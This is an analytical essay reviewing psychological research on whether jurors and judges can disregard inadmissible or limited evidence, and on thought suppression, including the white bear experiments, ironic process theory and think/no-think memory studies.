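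Four other studies on the list concern a related task. When a defendant faces several charges in one trial, the judge tells jurors to consider the evidence for each charge separately. This instruction had no effect in two of the experiments, and in one of those a more detailed version didn't help either. The report on the third called the instruction partly effective, but no statistically significant difference supported that. In the fourth, published in 1985, a more elaborate instruction reduced conviction rates, so limiting instructions can make some difference.

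Jurors may also find it harder to limit their use of evidence than to disregard it. Eichhorn cites an unpublished study by Cox and Tanford in which people followed instructions to disregard evidence more readily than instructions to limit its use. The same pattern appears when the experiments on prior convictions above are compared with the London study, in which an instruction to disregard a conviction removed its whole effect. But those studies differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

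### Sklansky's argument and the strongest reply

Sklansky argues that instructions about evidence, including limiting instructions, probably work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. He rejects the common view among lawyers that these instructions obviously don't work but courts have to pretend they do, and he argues that jury trials would survive without the pretence.

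He starts by distinguishing forgetting something from not using it, since a limiting instruction requires only the second. Judges regularly base decisions on some facts and put others aside, and the law would make little sense if people couldn't do this. Jurors also have to decide what each piece of evidence is relevant to before they can fit it into an account of the crime. This makes compliance possible, although it doesn't show that jurors comply.

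Sklansky then argues that an instruction can be worth giving even if the evidence still has some influence. Courts exclude much evidence because they expect jurors to give it too much weight, and an instruction that makes jurors rely on it less may solve most of that problem. Every trial also has other sources of error. He accepts that reducing the influence isn't enough for some evidence, such as evidence that appeals to racial prejudice, where even a small influence on the verdict may be intolerable.

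He bases his claim that instructions reduce the influence of evidence on the mock-jury experiments and the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues. This is the weakest step in his argument when applied to limiting instructions. He concedes that telling jurors to use a defendant's criminal record only to judge the defendant's credibility has either had no effect or backfired. By his own standards, he concedes too much. He cites five studies, but elsewhere criticises three of them, including the one by Wissler and Saks, for lacking a group that heard the evidence without the instruction. He says a fourth used an instruction so weak that jurors could have followed it to the letter and still drawn the forbidden inference. The findings are discouraging, but they don't establish that limiting instructions are useless.

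Sklansky's last premise is that trials don't depend on presuming that jurors always obey. If judges stopped trusting limiting instructions, they could weigh the value of evidence against the harm it might do, then admit it for every purpose or exclude it. They already do something similar under *Bruton*. In the fifty Arizona civil trials that Diamond and colleagues studied, limiting instructions were uncommon and rarely concerned anything important. His argument is a good answer to the claim that the jury system would collapse, but not to Thomas's more modest point that separate trials are expensive.

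The pretence also does harm, because judges who assume that no instruction works have little reason to insist on sensible ones. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the prosecutor asked character witnesses whether they had heard that the defendant had once been arrested for receiving stolen goods, and they had not. The judge told jurors not to assume that the arrest had happened, but to consider it when weighing what the witnesses said. Justice Robert Jackson admitted that the jury probably found this instruction almost unintelligible, but the Supreme Court approved it.

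The strongest reply to Sklansky holds even if limiting instructions partly work. Wissler and Saks argue that using a prior conviction to attack a defendant's credibility gains the prosecution very little, because jurors hardly trust him to begin with. In their experiment, he scored about 3.4 out of 10 for credibility, compared with about 7.4 for the other witnesses. The forbidden use, however, can lead to a wrongful conviction. Even an instruction that removed half of the forbidden influence would therefore leave the defendant worse off, with almost no legitimate benefit in return. Wissler and Saks conclude that courts should exclude prior convictions.

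Sklansky nearly agrees with them about prior convictions. A guilty defendant has a strong reason to lie whether or not he has a record, so the record is weak evidence about his honesty. It is often better evidence about whether he committed the crime, but jurors are told to use it only to judge his honesty. The rule also discourages defendants with records from testifying. Sklansky mainly objects to treating the failure of this instruction as proof that instructions about evidence fail in general, and he is right that it isn't proof. But most of the evidence for his more hopeful view comes from instructions to disregard evidence, and the experiments offer little support for extending that view to limiting instructions.

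## Why people fail to disregard information, and what helps

A juror who convicts because of evidence the judge has excluded may be unwilling or unable to set it aside. An unwilling juror needs a better reason to comply, but if the juror can't comply, it would be better if they never heard the evidence. Jurors may also misunderstand the judge, and Sandberg and colleagues note that much of the research on improving jury instructions assumes that they do.

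Psychologists have focused on four other explanations. Jurors may be unwilling to disregard information because of reactance or the wish for a just verdict, or unable to because of integration or monitoring.

### Reactance

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened, commonly known as reverse psychology. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an experiment in which people found a piece of music more attractive once it was no longer among their options. In another, people who supported a position largely reversed their view after hearing that they had no choice but to agree. Jurors who expect to weigh all the evidence might react the same way to an order to ignore some of it.

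If so, a more forceful order should make jurors rely more on the information they were told to disregard. The wish for a just verdict doesn't lead to this prediction, because it gives jurors a reason to ignore a firm order but no reason to do the opposite of what it says.

Wolf and Montgomery (1977) tested the prediction by varying how strongly a judge told mock jurors to disregard testimony. According to *When Objections Backfire*, jurors who received a specific and firm admonition reported a greater desire to consider the testimony than jurors who did not, and the testimony influenced them. Their reported desire is better evidence of reactance than their verdicts alone. But the judge in this experiment gave an almost unintelligible reason for excluding the testimony, a police officer's account of a stakeout. People may resent a forceful order more when the reason for it makes no sense,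 so the experiment doesn't show that a forceful order with a clear reason would backfire.

In their 2000 review of the psychology behind these failures, Lieberman and Arndt emphasized reactance, suggesting that jurors may often be motivated to maintain their freedom. As quoted in *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, they concluded that in most research jurors did not follow limiting instructions, and that the instructions could make jurors pay more attention to the evidence. The meta-analysis Steblay and colleagues published six years later fits partial compliance better than backfire. Reactance could still weaken instructions without reversing their effect, but if it were the main influence on jurors, backfire should be much more common.

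### Wanting a just verdict

Jurors may use evidence they were told to disregard because they think their job is to reach the right answer. If a man admits to murder in a recorded phone call, the recording is equally informative whether or not the police had a warrant. If so, we would expect jurors to disregard evidence when the judge gives them a reason to doubt it, but to resist doing so when the only objection is that the police broke the rules.

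Kassin and Sommers (1997) tested this with college students, who read about a weak case against a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. In some versions the police had recorded him making incriminating statements to a friend. Wistrich and colleagues give the conviction rates:

| What the mock jurors learned | Share voting guilty |
|---|---|
| No recording (N) | 24% |
| Recording, which the judge admits over an objection (M) | 79% |
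| Recording, which the judge tells them to disregard because the police had no warrant (I) | 55% |
| Recording, which the judge tells them to disregard because it is largely inaudible (I) | 24% |

The share removed was 24/55, or about 0.44, when the reason was the missing warrant, and 1 when it was the poor sound. The first figure may overstate the instruction's effect, because jurors in the M group heard the judge overrule an objection, which can make evidence more influential.

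The second figure has a bigger problem, which is that a recording nobody can make out is poor evidence even if the judge allows it. Kassin and Sommers had no group that learned about the poor sound but remained free to use the recording, so the instruction to disregard it may have added little. Still, these jurors convicted no more often than jurors who didn't know about the recording, which counts against the view that people can never undo the effect of what they have heard.

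Personality research also suggests that some jurors are unwilling to disregard evidence. In *Conviction proneness and the authoritarian juror*, Werner, Kagehiro and Strube (1982) used a questionnaire to measure authoritarian attitudes in 120 students. The students also read a case in which a wiretap either incriminated or cleared the defendant, and the judge either admitted or excluded it. The results fitted a bias for or against the defendant better than a difference in ability, which should have given authoritarian jurors trouble with both kinds of wiretap. Thompson and colleagues' jurors also disregarded inadmissible evidence selectively, ignoring evidence of guilt but not of innocence.

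Other results are harder to assign to one explanation. Jonathan Casper, a political scientist, studied how mock jurors decide claims by people who sue the police over illegal searches. According to *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), jurors awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when they knew the search had turned up wrongdoing, compared with more than 65% when it had found nothing or they didn't know the result. A judge's order to disregard the result did not seem to help. Jurors may not have wanted to reward a wrongdoer. They may also have shown hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, which would make the search seem more reasonable.

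### Evidence that changes how jurors see the rest of the case

Hindsight bias is an example of integration, in which new information changes how people interpret the other information they have. According to the story model of jury decisions, jurors arrange the evidence into a narrative. Once they know about a confession, they may take a defendant's nervous answer as a sign of guilt, and keep doing so after they stop relying on the confession.

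Wistrich and colleagues illustrate this with a passage from an old memory experiment. It describes arranging things into groups, taking care not to do too many at once, and going somewhere else if facilities are lacking. Readers find it baffling until they learn that the title is "washing clothes". After that, they can't become confused again by deciding to ignore the title.

If integration is at work, information should keep influencing people even after they learn that it is false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some students that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, then revealed that all the notes were fake. The students still predicted results in line with their bogus scores for a real version of the task. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. Wistrich and colleagues attribute much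 of it to explanations that the students had invented for their scores. One student had decided that she was good at the task because she liked the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself.

An experiment by Golding and Hauselt (1994) is closer to a courtroom and separates integration from the wish to be accurate. Some participants heard unflattering gossip about a teaching assistant from someone secretly working with the researchers. They then rated how nice the assistant was from 1 to 10.

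| What participants heard | Average rating | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 9.33 | |
| Gossip | 6.58 | |
| Gossip, then "I probably shouldn't have told you" and a request to disregard it | 6.71 | 0.05 |
| Gossip, then a correction that it was about someone else and a request to disregard it | 8.09 | 0.55 |

Asking people to forget a woman's indiscretion did almost nothing to restore their opinion of her, while telling them that someone else had committed it removed more than half of the damage. People evidently took into account whether the gossip was true, as the just-verdict explanation predicts. But that explanation can't account for the remaining 45% of the damage, because nobody has a good reason to think less of a woman for something another person did.

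Mock juries also show signs of integration. Hans and Doob's juries considered the other evidence against the defendant stronger when they knew about a previous conviction. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Inadmissible Evidence*, Carretta and Moreland (1983) had 270 students discuss a murder case in groups of six, and found that an inadmissible wiretap biased the discussion as well as jurors' own judgments. A juror who stops mentioning the wiretap may therefore still repeat arguments it inspired.

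### Monitoring for the forbidden thought

According to ironic process theory, jurors who try not to think about evidence have to check whether they are thinking about it, which keeps it easy to recall. The problem should get worse when people have a lot else to think about, as jurors do.

Sandberg and colleagues cite some support for this from a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words while trying not to be distracted by their meaning. People under a heavier mental load were more responsive to the inadmissible evidence. But the task measures attention rather than verdicts, and monitoring can explain why evidence stays in mind without explaining why it changes the decision.

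### Experiments with judges

Judges are a good test of these explanations because they know what the rules require and usually understand their purpose. Wistrich and colleagues gave questionnaires to 265 judges at five training conferences. Each questionnaire contained several short cases, and the researchers randomly varied whether a case included inadmissible information. In most cases that included it, the judge first had to rule on whether to admit it. The right-hand column below leaves out the judges who admitted the information.

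| Information to disregard | What the judges decided | Never saw it | Saw it but had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
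| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old convictions for swindling | Median award | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a search | Found that the police had good grounds to search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

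Five of the differences were significant. The difference for the swindling convictions was only marginally significant, and those in the last two rows were not significant. The experiment can't show what share of the influence the judges removed, because it had no true M group. Some judges admitted the disputed information, but they chose to, probably because they thought it mattered more than the other judges did.

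The judges' failures are strong evidence against the idea that jurors merely misunderstand their instructions. The information still influenced judges who had excluded it themselves or had just read a reminder that it was inadmissible. Reactance is also unlikely to explain the failures of judges who had excluded the information themselves. In an earlier experiment, judges and laypeople reacted similarly to inadmissible evidence of repairs made after an accident. But those judges read that a colleague had excluded the evidence, and Wistrich and colleagues suspected that this might have provoked reactance.

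Wistrich and colleagues think the judges generally tried to follow the rules but couldn't. They concede that the judges who acquitted in the rape case might have believed justice required it. The settlement talks are better evidence that judges couldn't ignore what they had heard. When people estimate an uncertain number, any figure they have recently seen tends to pull the estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature after the researchers asked whether it was above 558°F. Anchoring also explains the size of the awards. If the judges had deliberately relied on the $175,000 demand, they probably wouldn't have awarded an average of $612,000.

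Judges also sometimes succeeded in disregarding information. The written confession matched the robbery perfectly and included a detail that the police had not told the suspect, yet judges who read it were hardly more likely to convict than those who did not. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can ignore powerful evidence. But the samples were small, so the result doesn't prove that the confession had no influence. In the search case, the researchers had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points. The defendants were also hypothetical, which makes them easier to acquit than real ones.

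Judges ignored a confession but not a settlement demand. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may do better when a higher court is likely to review the decision. Appeals courts often reconsider searches and convictions, but they can rarely do much about damages or an acquittal. Judges might instead take constitutional rights especially seriously, but the researchers doubt that judges care less about a client's confidential talks with a lawyer. If the explanation about review is right, the judges' failures were partly due to a lack of effort, but the researchers say they would need more data to know.

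In the search case, judges may instead have used a rule of thumb that an officer's claim to have smelled drugs is not enough to justify opening a car boot. A judge who applies such a rule doesn't have to imagine not knowing what the police found, because the rule doesn't depend on it. Some judges preferred to avoid the problem altogether. In the case about the private admission, one drew an extra box on the questionnaire, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it.

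### What helps

Giving a reason helps if it makes the evidence less believable, as it did in Kassin and Sommers's experiment, but a legal reason may not help. Wistrich and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Pickel in which explaining why the evidence was inadmissible worked significantly worse than giving no explanation. The meta-analysis likewise found that instructions were less effective when the judge said the police had obtained the evidence illegally. Judges can't always give the kind of reason that helps, since they can't honestly describe a clear recording as inaudible.

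Raising suspicion about why someone introduced evidence may help jurors disregard it, even if the evidence seems reliable. Sandberg and colleagues describe two studies by Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997) that tested this. In one, mock jurors read a newspaper article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing incriminating information. In the other, the lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned the prosecutor's motives for bringing it up. In both studies, these jurors' verdicts were similar to those of jurors who had never encountered the information. A defence lawyer could raise such suspicion in a closing argument, but a judge who did so would no longer appear impartial.

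There is some evidence that deliberation helps too. *The effect of jury deliberations on jurors' propensity to disregard inadmissible evidence* (London and Nunez, 2000) reports two experiments in which inadmissible evidence biased mock jurors before they deliberated, and discussion reduced the bias. In the first experiment, jurors who had deliberated disregarded incriminating evidence that the judge had excluded to protect the defendant's right to a fair process. Jurors often resist this kind of reason when they decide alone, so a group may be able to make them take it seriously. The second experiment repeated the result with weaker evidence. It also found that jurors misjudged how much the evidence had affected their verdicts, which would make it hard for them to correct for it unaided. Discussion doesn't always help, though. Hans and Doob found that it increased the effect of a criminal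 record.

Sandberg and colleagues tested several remedies at once, using a method from public health called the multiphase optimization strategy. Researchers first try out the parts of a possible treatment in different combinations, then test the most promising package. The four parts were:

- **Suspicion**: the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised an old conviction because its case was weak.
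- **A substantive reason**: the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- **Commitment**: jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- **Advice**: jurors suggested ways to help future jurors disregard such evidence.

In the first study, 322 people read about the bar shooting. All of them received the judge's instruction, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the 16 combinations of the four extra measures. None of the measures had a significant effect by itself, and the substantive reason had a slight, non-significant effect in the wrong direction. But Sandberg and colleagues chose to use all four together because their combined interaction was significant (p = 0.03). They reported that the chance of a "not guilty" vote rose from 48% with none of the measures to 60% with all four.

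This is weak evidence for the package. The analysis tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests, so there was a better than even chance that at least one would appear significant even if nothing worked. Because of how the researchers coded the data, the significant term compares people who received an even number of measures with people who received an odd number. Zero and four are both even, so the term groups people who received the package with people who received only the plain instruction, instead of comparing them.

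In the second study's direct comparison, the conviction rate was 46.5% with the instruction alone and 37.2% with the full package, so the odds of a guilty vote were 1.47 times as high without the package. This difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.049, or 0.098 in the usual two-tailed test). A test across all four groups found no significant differences.

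Even if the difference is real, the package may have made jurors more lenient rather than better at disregarding the old conviction. The old conviction had barely affected verdicts in the first place, and people who received the package voted to convict less often than people who never heard about the old conviction (43.5%). A defence lawyer who calls the prosecution's case weak is also giving jurors an argument for acquittal.

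### Unwilling or unable?

The just-verdict explanation is best supported when evidence is reliable but unlawfully obtained, such as a clear wiretap. Jurors discount such evidence far more when they have reason to doubt it, so much of their failure to disregard it seems to be unwillingness. Unwillingness probably doesn't explain all of it. In Engel and colleagues' wiretap experiment, the recording still had a clear effect despite appeals to fairness and a small payment, although a small payment may not outweigh a juror's wish to convict a guilty man.

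Inability is a better explanation than unwillingness when the information is a number or shapes an impression of a person. Anchoring affected even judges who had every reason to follow the rule, and false gossip continued to harm someone's reputation after it was corrected. The experiments can't separate the two explanations when the information is a rape complainant's sexual history or a criminal record. A judge or juror might use such information deliberately, or might sincerely try to disregard it and still find the person less believable.

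Reactance is a plausible explanation when an order is forceful and poorly justified, but there is little evidence that it explains most failures. The evidence that monitoring changes verdicts is even weaker.

When people can't disregard information, persuading them to try harder won't help much. Wistrich and colleagues recommend having different judges supervise settlement talks and decide the case, so that the judge who sets the damages never hears the settlement demand.

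## Trying not to think of something

The idea that jurors keep evidence in mind by checking for it comes from research on a simpler task, in which people spend a few minutes trying not to think of something. The research supports a narrower claim than popular accounts, which usually say that the attempt makes people think of it more. In some experiments, practice at suppressing a memory made people more likely to forget it.

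### The white bear experiment

The white bear comes from Dostoevsky, who is said to have challenged his brother not to think of one. In *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, Wegner and colleagues gave the same challenge to 34 students at Trinity University in Texas. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and practised for five minutes saying aloud whatever came to mind. The researchers then randomly split the students into two groups of 17.

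The first group spent the next five minutes thinking aloud as before, except that they had to try not to think of a white bear. Whenever they said "white bear" or one came to mind, they rang a bell on the table. For another five minutes they tried to think of a white bear, still ringing the bell each time. The second group did the same two tasks in the opposite order. Adding up the rings and the spoken mentions, and counting a mention that came with a ring only once, gives these averages:

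| Group | While trying not to think of the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Suppressed second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

On average, the students thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to. They could usually avoid the thought while talking about something else, but it tended to return when they finished a sentence and fell silent.

The common retelling confuses immediate enhancement, in which a thought becomes more frequent while people suppress it, with rebound, in which it becomes more frequent after they stop. The students showed only rebound. In the first five minutes, students suppressing the bear thought of it 6.3 times, compared with 16.4 times for students trying to think of it. Students who had already suppressed the bear thought of it 22.1 times when they were free to, about 35% more than students who started by thinking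 of it. Their bell-ringing also sped up over that five-minute period, while in every other period it slowed down.

This rebound occurred when the researchers had asked the students to think of the bear, so the experiment doesn't show that the thought comes back uninvited when people are trying to do something else. The two averages in the right-hand column also come from different points in the experiment, so practice at the task may account for some of the difference. Tiredness probably doesn't, since it should have lowered the later count.

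A second experiment, with 49 usable recordings, added a group who were told to think of a red Volkswagen as a distraction if a white bear came to mind.

| Group | While trying not to think of the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed second | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Suppressed first | 9.2 | 34.1 |
| Suppressed first, with the Volkswagen | 5.9 | 21.0 |

The rebound appeared again, and thinking of the Volkswagen significantly reduced it, but didn't reliably help people keep the bear out of mind while they were suppressing. Even during suppression, the students who suppressed first without the Volkswagen reported more thoughts of the bear than the group that suppressed second. Perhaps they were readier to report thoughts, in which case some of the rebound is not real. Wegner and colleagues also measured how many seconds each student spent talking about the bear. By this measure,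 the groups were about equal during suppression, but the evidence for a rebound was only marginally significant (p < .06).

Wegner and colleagues explained the rebound by "negative cueing". Someone avoiding the bear thinks of the light switch, then the carpet, then last night's dinner, and each becomes faintly associated with the bear as something that isn't the bear. When the ban ends, the room is full of reminders. A person who always thinks of a Volkswagen instead creates only one. The researchers proposed that the rebound should therefore shrink if people move to a different room before the second period, but they did not test this. One result doesn't obviously fit the explanation. If the Volkswagen protects people, those who mentioned it more often should have had fewer bear thoughts later. They did not, although a group of 17 is too small to settle the matter.

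They rejected reactance as an explanation. An order to think of a bear restricts a person's freedom as much as an order not to, so the students who started by thinking of it should have been unusually good at avoiding it afterwards, but they weren't. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people resent both orders equally, and most people probably find a ban more annoying. *Taming the white bear* later suggested that people suppress a thought better when they feel they have permission to think it, even if they are mentally busy.

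### Ironic process theory

Negative cueing explains what happens after suppression. In *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), Wegner proposed a broader theory that also says when suppression should fail while it is going on. According to this theory, controlling a thought takes two processes:

- An operating process searches for other things to think about. It is deliberate and takes effort.
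- A monitoring process checks for the unwanted thought, to find out whether the operating process is still needed. It is automatic and takes little effort.

A dieter who doesn't want to think about cake might plan a holiday instead. As long as the holiday holds her attention, the monitoring process does little harm and helps by alerting her when thoughts of cake return. But to detect those thoughts, it has to stay sensitive to them. If she then has to remember a phone number or hurry to finish a report, the operating process loses some of the capacity it needs, while the monitoring process loses hardly any. She becomes more sensitive to thoughts of cake when she is least able to replace them.

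Psychologists call such demands mental load, or cognitive load. Experimenters have created it by having people memorise a string of digits, give word associations under time pressure or put up with pain. The theory can also explain rebound, if people stop looking for distractions before the monitoring has died down.

Ironic process theory implies that people who try to suppress a thought while mentally busy can end up thinking it more often than if they hadn't tried. This is a bolder prediction than the one shared by any theory on which suppression takes effort, that busy people suppress less well. Ironic process theory also implies that people trying to concentrate while mentally busy should be unusually prone to distraction.

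### What the meta-analyses found

In a 2001 meta-analysis of controlled studies, also called *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, Abramowitz, Tolin and Street found a small to moderate rebound. Its size depended on what people suppressed and how the experimenters measured the thoughts. People with a clinical diagnosis did not show a larger rebound than others, though few of the studies included them.

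Neither this meta-analysis nor a later one found immediate enhancement. Wang and colleagues thought this was because most experiments had left people with nothing else to do, so they took 83 results from 31 studies and separated the studies that imposed mental load from those that did not. The table gives their findings as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A positive d means that people who suppressed the thought had it more than people who concentrated on it.

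| When the thought was measured | Mental load during suppression | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression | Yes | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| Afterwards | No | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Afterwards | Yes | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 |

The first row shows by far the largest effect. Without load, people suppressing a thought had it much less than people concentrating on it. With load, the difference reversed, as the theory predicts.

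The rebound is small. A d of 0.19 means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had suppressed the thought would have it more often about 55% of the time. The last row is too uncertain to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that rebound occurs regardless of load. It rests on three results, and its interval includes both a large rebound and a large effect in the opposite direction.

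A more serious doubt is whether the rebound is real. Wang and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and when they corrected for it the rebound was no longer statistically significant, though the large negative effect during suppression remained. They caution that the correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. But the individual results look weak even without it. A 2025 review by Niczyporuk, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reports that the effect was in the opposite direction to a rebound in 18% of the cases in the 2001 meta-analysis and 46% of those that Wang and colleagues collected.

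Nobody knows how long a rebound would last, because experimenters have mostly measured it for no longer than the suppression period lasted. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the rebound persists beyond the first ten minutes.

### Compared with whom, and counted how?

Most of these comparisons are with people who were trying to think of the bear. Wang and colleagues left out experiments whose only comparison group could think about anything. They reasoned that an ironic effect is the failure of a goal, and people who are thinking freely have no goal to fail at. That makes sense for testing the theory, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to try to suppress a thought, because the alternative is usually to leave the thought alone, not to concentrate on it.

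The −1.38 therefore doesn't show that suppression works better than doing nothing, so Niczyporuk goes too far in treating it as evidence that suppression is effective while people are doing it. The 1987 experiments can't answer the question either, because they had no N group, and no M group that heard about the bear and was then free to think about anything. People told not to think about the bear almost certainly thought about it more often than an N group would have, but they may have thought about it less often than an M group would have.

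The same gap makes the result under load hard to interpret. If load only weakened people's efforts, both groups should have drifted towards thinking of the bear as often as people do when left alone, and the difference between them would have shrunk towards zero without reversing. A true reversal means that the suppressors thought of the bear more than they would have if left alone, the concentrators thought of it less, or both. The theory predicts both effects, but only the first would mean that suppression backfired, and comparing the two groups can't show which occurred.

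Experimenters also disagree about what to count, such as whether a student should ring the bell when they remember the instruction or only when they picture the bear. The usual method relies on students noticing and reporting their own thoughts, and they may hide some of them. In a follow-up that Wegner and colleagues describe, students who had not practised thinking aloud reported fewer unwanted thoughts during suppression, perhaps because they were less comfortable admitting them.

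To get round this, some researchers infer how active a thought is from reaction times, for example from how much a related word slows someone down in a Stroop task. Niczyporuk notes that these measures don't always correlate with how often people say they had the thought, so it is unclear what they capture. This matters for the finding about load because, according to Wang and colleagues, the studies that found immediate enhancement under load mostly used indirect measures, while the one study that failed to find it asked people to report their own thoughts. The difference between −1.38 and 0.34 could therefore be partly due to how the thoughts were measured. One of the studies, by Wegner and Erber in 1992, tested people with and without load in the same experiment, and the effect did reverse. That is better evidence than the comparison across studies, but Wegner was also the psychologist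 who proposed the theory.

Immediate enhancement may occur in people who are busy or under stress, but only a handful of studies support this. There is little sign of it in people who can give the task their full attention.

### Suppressing a memory when something brings it up

Another line of research reaches almost the opposite conclusion about what happens after suppression. Anderson and Green introduced the think/no-think task in 2001. People first learn several dozen pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then see the first word of a pair for a few seconds at a time. For some pairs they have to recall the second word, and for others they have to keep it out of mind. A third set of pairs does not appear at this stage and serves as a baseline. Finally, people take a surprise test in which they try to recall the second word of every pair.

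People tend to remember the words they suppressed less well than baseline words, which they learned but received no further instruction about. Psychologists call this suppression-induced forgetting. The baseline is a proper condition M because people had met the words without being told to suppress them. If the ironic account applied here, the suppressed words should have become easier to recall.

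People seem to forget the suppressed word itself, not just its connection to the hint. They still tend to recall fewer suppressed words when experimenters replace "ordeal" with a new hint, such as "insect" and the letter r, though the effect is less robust. The forgetting also persists when the experimenter pays people for every word they recall, so they don't seem to be holding back words to please anyone. In brain scans, suppression goes with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and less in the hippocampus, which is involved in retrieving memories.

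Niczyporuk reports that two meta-analyses found small to moderate forgetting in healthy people, and considers this evidence stronger than the evidence for rebound. But some replications have failed. In *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues describe three experiments that failed to replicate the original finding. *Suppression-induced forgetting*, a preregistered replication, tested 150 people online and found almost no effect (d = 0.03). The data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, though the researchers caution that running the task online may have affected the result. In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up*, Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) measured how quickly people recalled the words and found that suppression did not make them slower.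 A larger replication at several sites was still under way when Niczyporuk wrote.

The two tasks differ in ways that could explain why one seems to produce rebound and the other forgetting:

| | White bear | Think/no-think |
|---|---|---|
| What people suppress | One thought | About a dozen |
| How long each attempt lasts | Several minutes | A few seconds |
| Does the instruction name the thought? | Yes | No, only a word paired with it |
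| Measure | How often the thought occurs | Memory for it later |

Anderson and Huddleston think the main problem with the white bear task is that the instruction names the thought. To follow it, a student has to remember what it forbids, which means thinking of the bear. In the think/no-think task, the instruction is only to avoid thinking of whatever goes with "ordeal", without naming it. A developer who writes "do not mention competitors" in a system prompt names the forbidden thing, as does a judge who repeats the evidence while telling jurors to disregard it.

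Niczyporuk replies that the white bear task is realistic because people often know exactly which thought they want to avoid, and that naming the thought doesn't make suppression hopeless. Both points seem right, but they leave open whether people would do better if nobody named the thought.

### Practice with real fears

Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tried a version of the task with people's own fears, which are more upsetting than words like "roach". During the Covid-19 pandemic, they recruited 120 adults in 16 countries. The participants listed things they feared might happen to them, along with hopes and neutral events, and chose a reminder word and a key detail for each.

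Over three days of training by video call, 61 of them practised suppressing fears. The reminder appeared for four seconds, and they had to recognise which fear it stood for and then stop themselves from imagining that fear. They did this 36 times for each fear. The other 59 practised suppressing neutral events. Everyone also had a comparable set of events that they didn't suppress.

Right after training, people recalled fewer key details of the suppressed events than of the others, and found the suppressed events less vivid and less upsetting. Mamat and Anderson also checked whether the averages hid individuals who got worse. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears reported that these had become more vivid, but five reported the same about fears they had not suppressed. Fifteen people felt more anxious about the suppressed fears, and fifteen about the others. More intense fears did not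 rebound either.

Three months later, the suppressed fears were no more forgotten than the others, and no less vivid or upsetting. Both kinds were still less vivid than before the training. The specific effect of suppression on memory had therefore worn off, but the suppressed fears had not rebounded.

The effects on mental health are harder to judge. Immediately after training, people who had suppressed fears improved more on a combined measure than people who had suppressed neutral events, but only just significantly (p = 0.045). After three months, the groups did not differ overall. People who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before training, and the most anxious among them had improved most, which was not true of the neutral group. Four out of five participants said they had kept using suppression on their own.

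These results are strong evidence against the warning that suppressing a fear is bound to make it worse, but weaker evidence that suppression made people feel better. People who practised suppressing a fear also faced a reminder of it 36 times, and facing reminders is itself a treatment for anxiety. Nobody faced reminders of the comparison fears, so the experiment can't separate the effect of suppression from the effect of the reminders. Mamat and Anderson suspect that their method works partly through the brain circuits involved in unlearning fear. Repeated reminders should normally strengthen a memory, so they are a poor explanation for the forgetting, but they might well explain why the fears became less upsetting.

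Many clinicians remain wary of suppression. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder often try to suppress their thoughts without success, and a first-line treatment for both conditions is exposure therapy, in which patients confront distressing thoughts. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, attribute some of the distrust to suppression's association with discredited claims about recovering repressed memories.

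Clinicians also cite studies in which people who score high on the White Bear Suppression Inventory, a questionnaire, have more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Only some of its questions are about trying to avoid thoughts; others are about having intrusive thoughts. When researchers analyze the two kinds of question separately, the symptoms correlate mostly with the ones about intrusive thoughts. People who have more unwanted thoughts also have more occasion to suppress them, so the correlation is weak evidence that suppression causes harm.

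### From thoughts to judgments and actions

Judges and developers care about thoughts mainly because they affect what people or models do next. In 1994, Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues applied the white bear design to judgments of other people. They showed students a photograph of a skinhead and asked them to describe a typical day in his life. Half of the students were told to avoid stereotypes, and they wrote less stereotyped descriptions than the others. Everyone then described a second skinhead without that instruction, and this time the students who had avoided stereotypes wrote the more stereotyped descriptions. In a related experiment, students who had suppressed the stereotype later chose to sit further from a chair they thought belonged to the skinhead.

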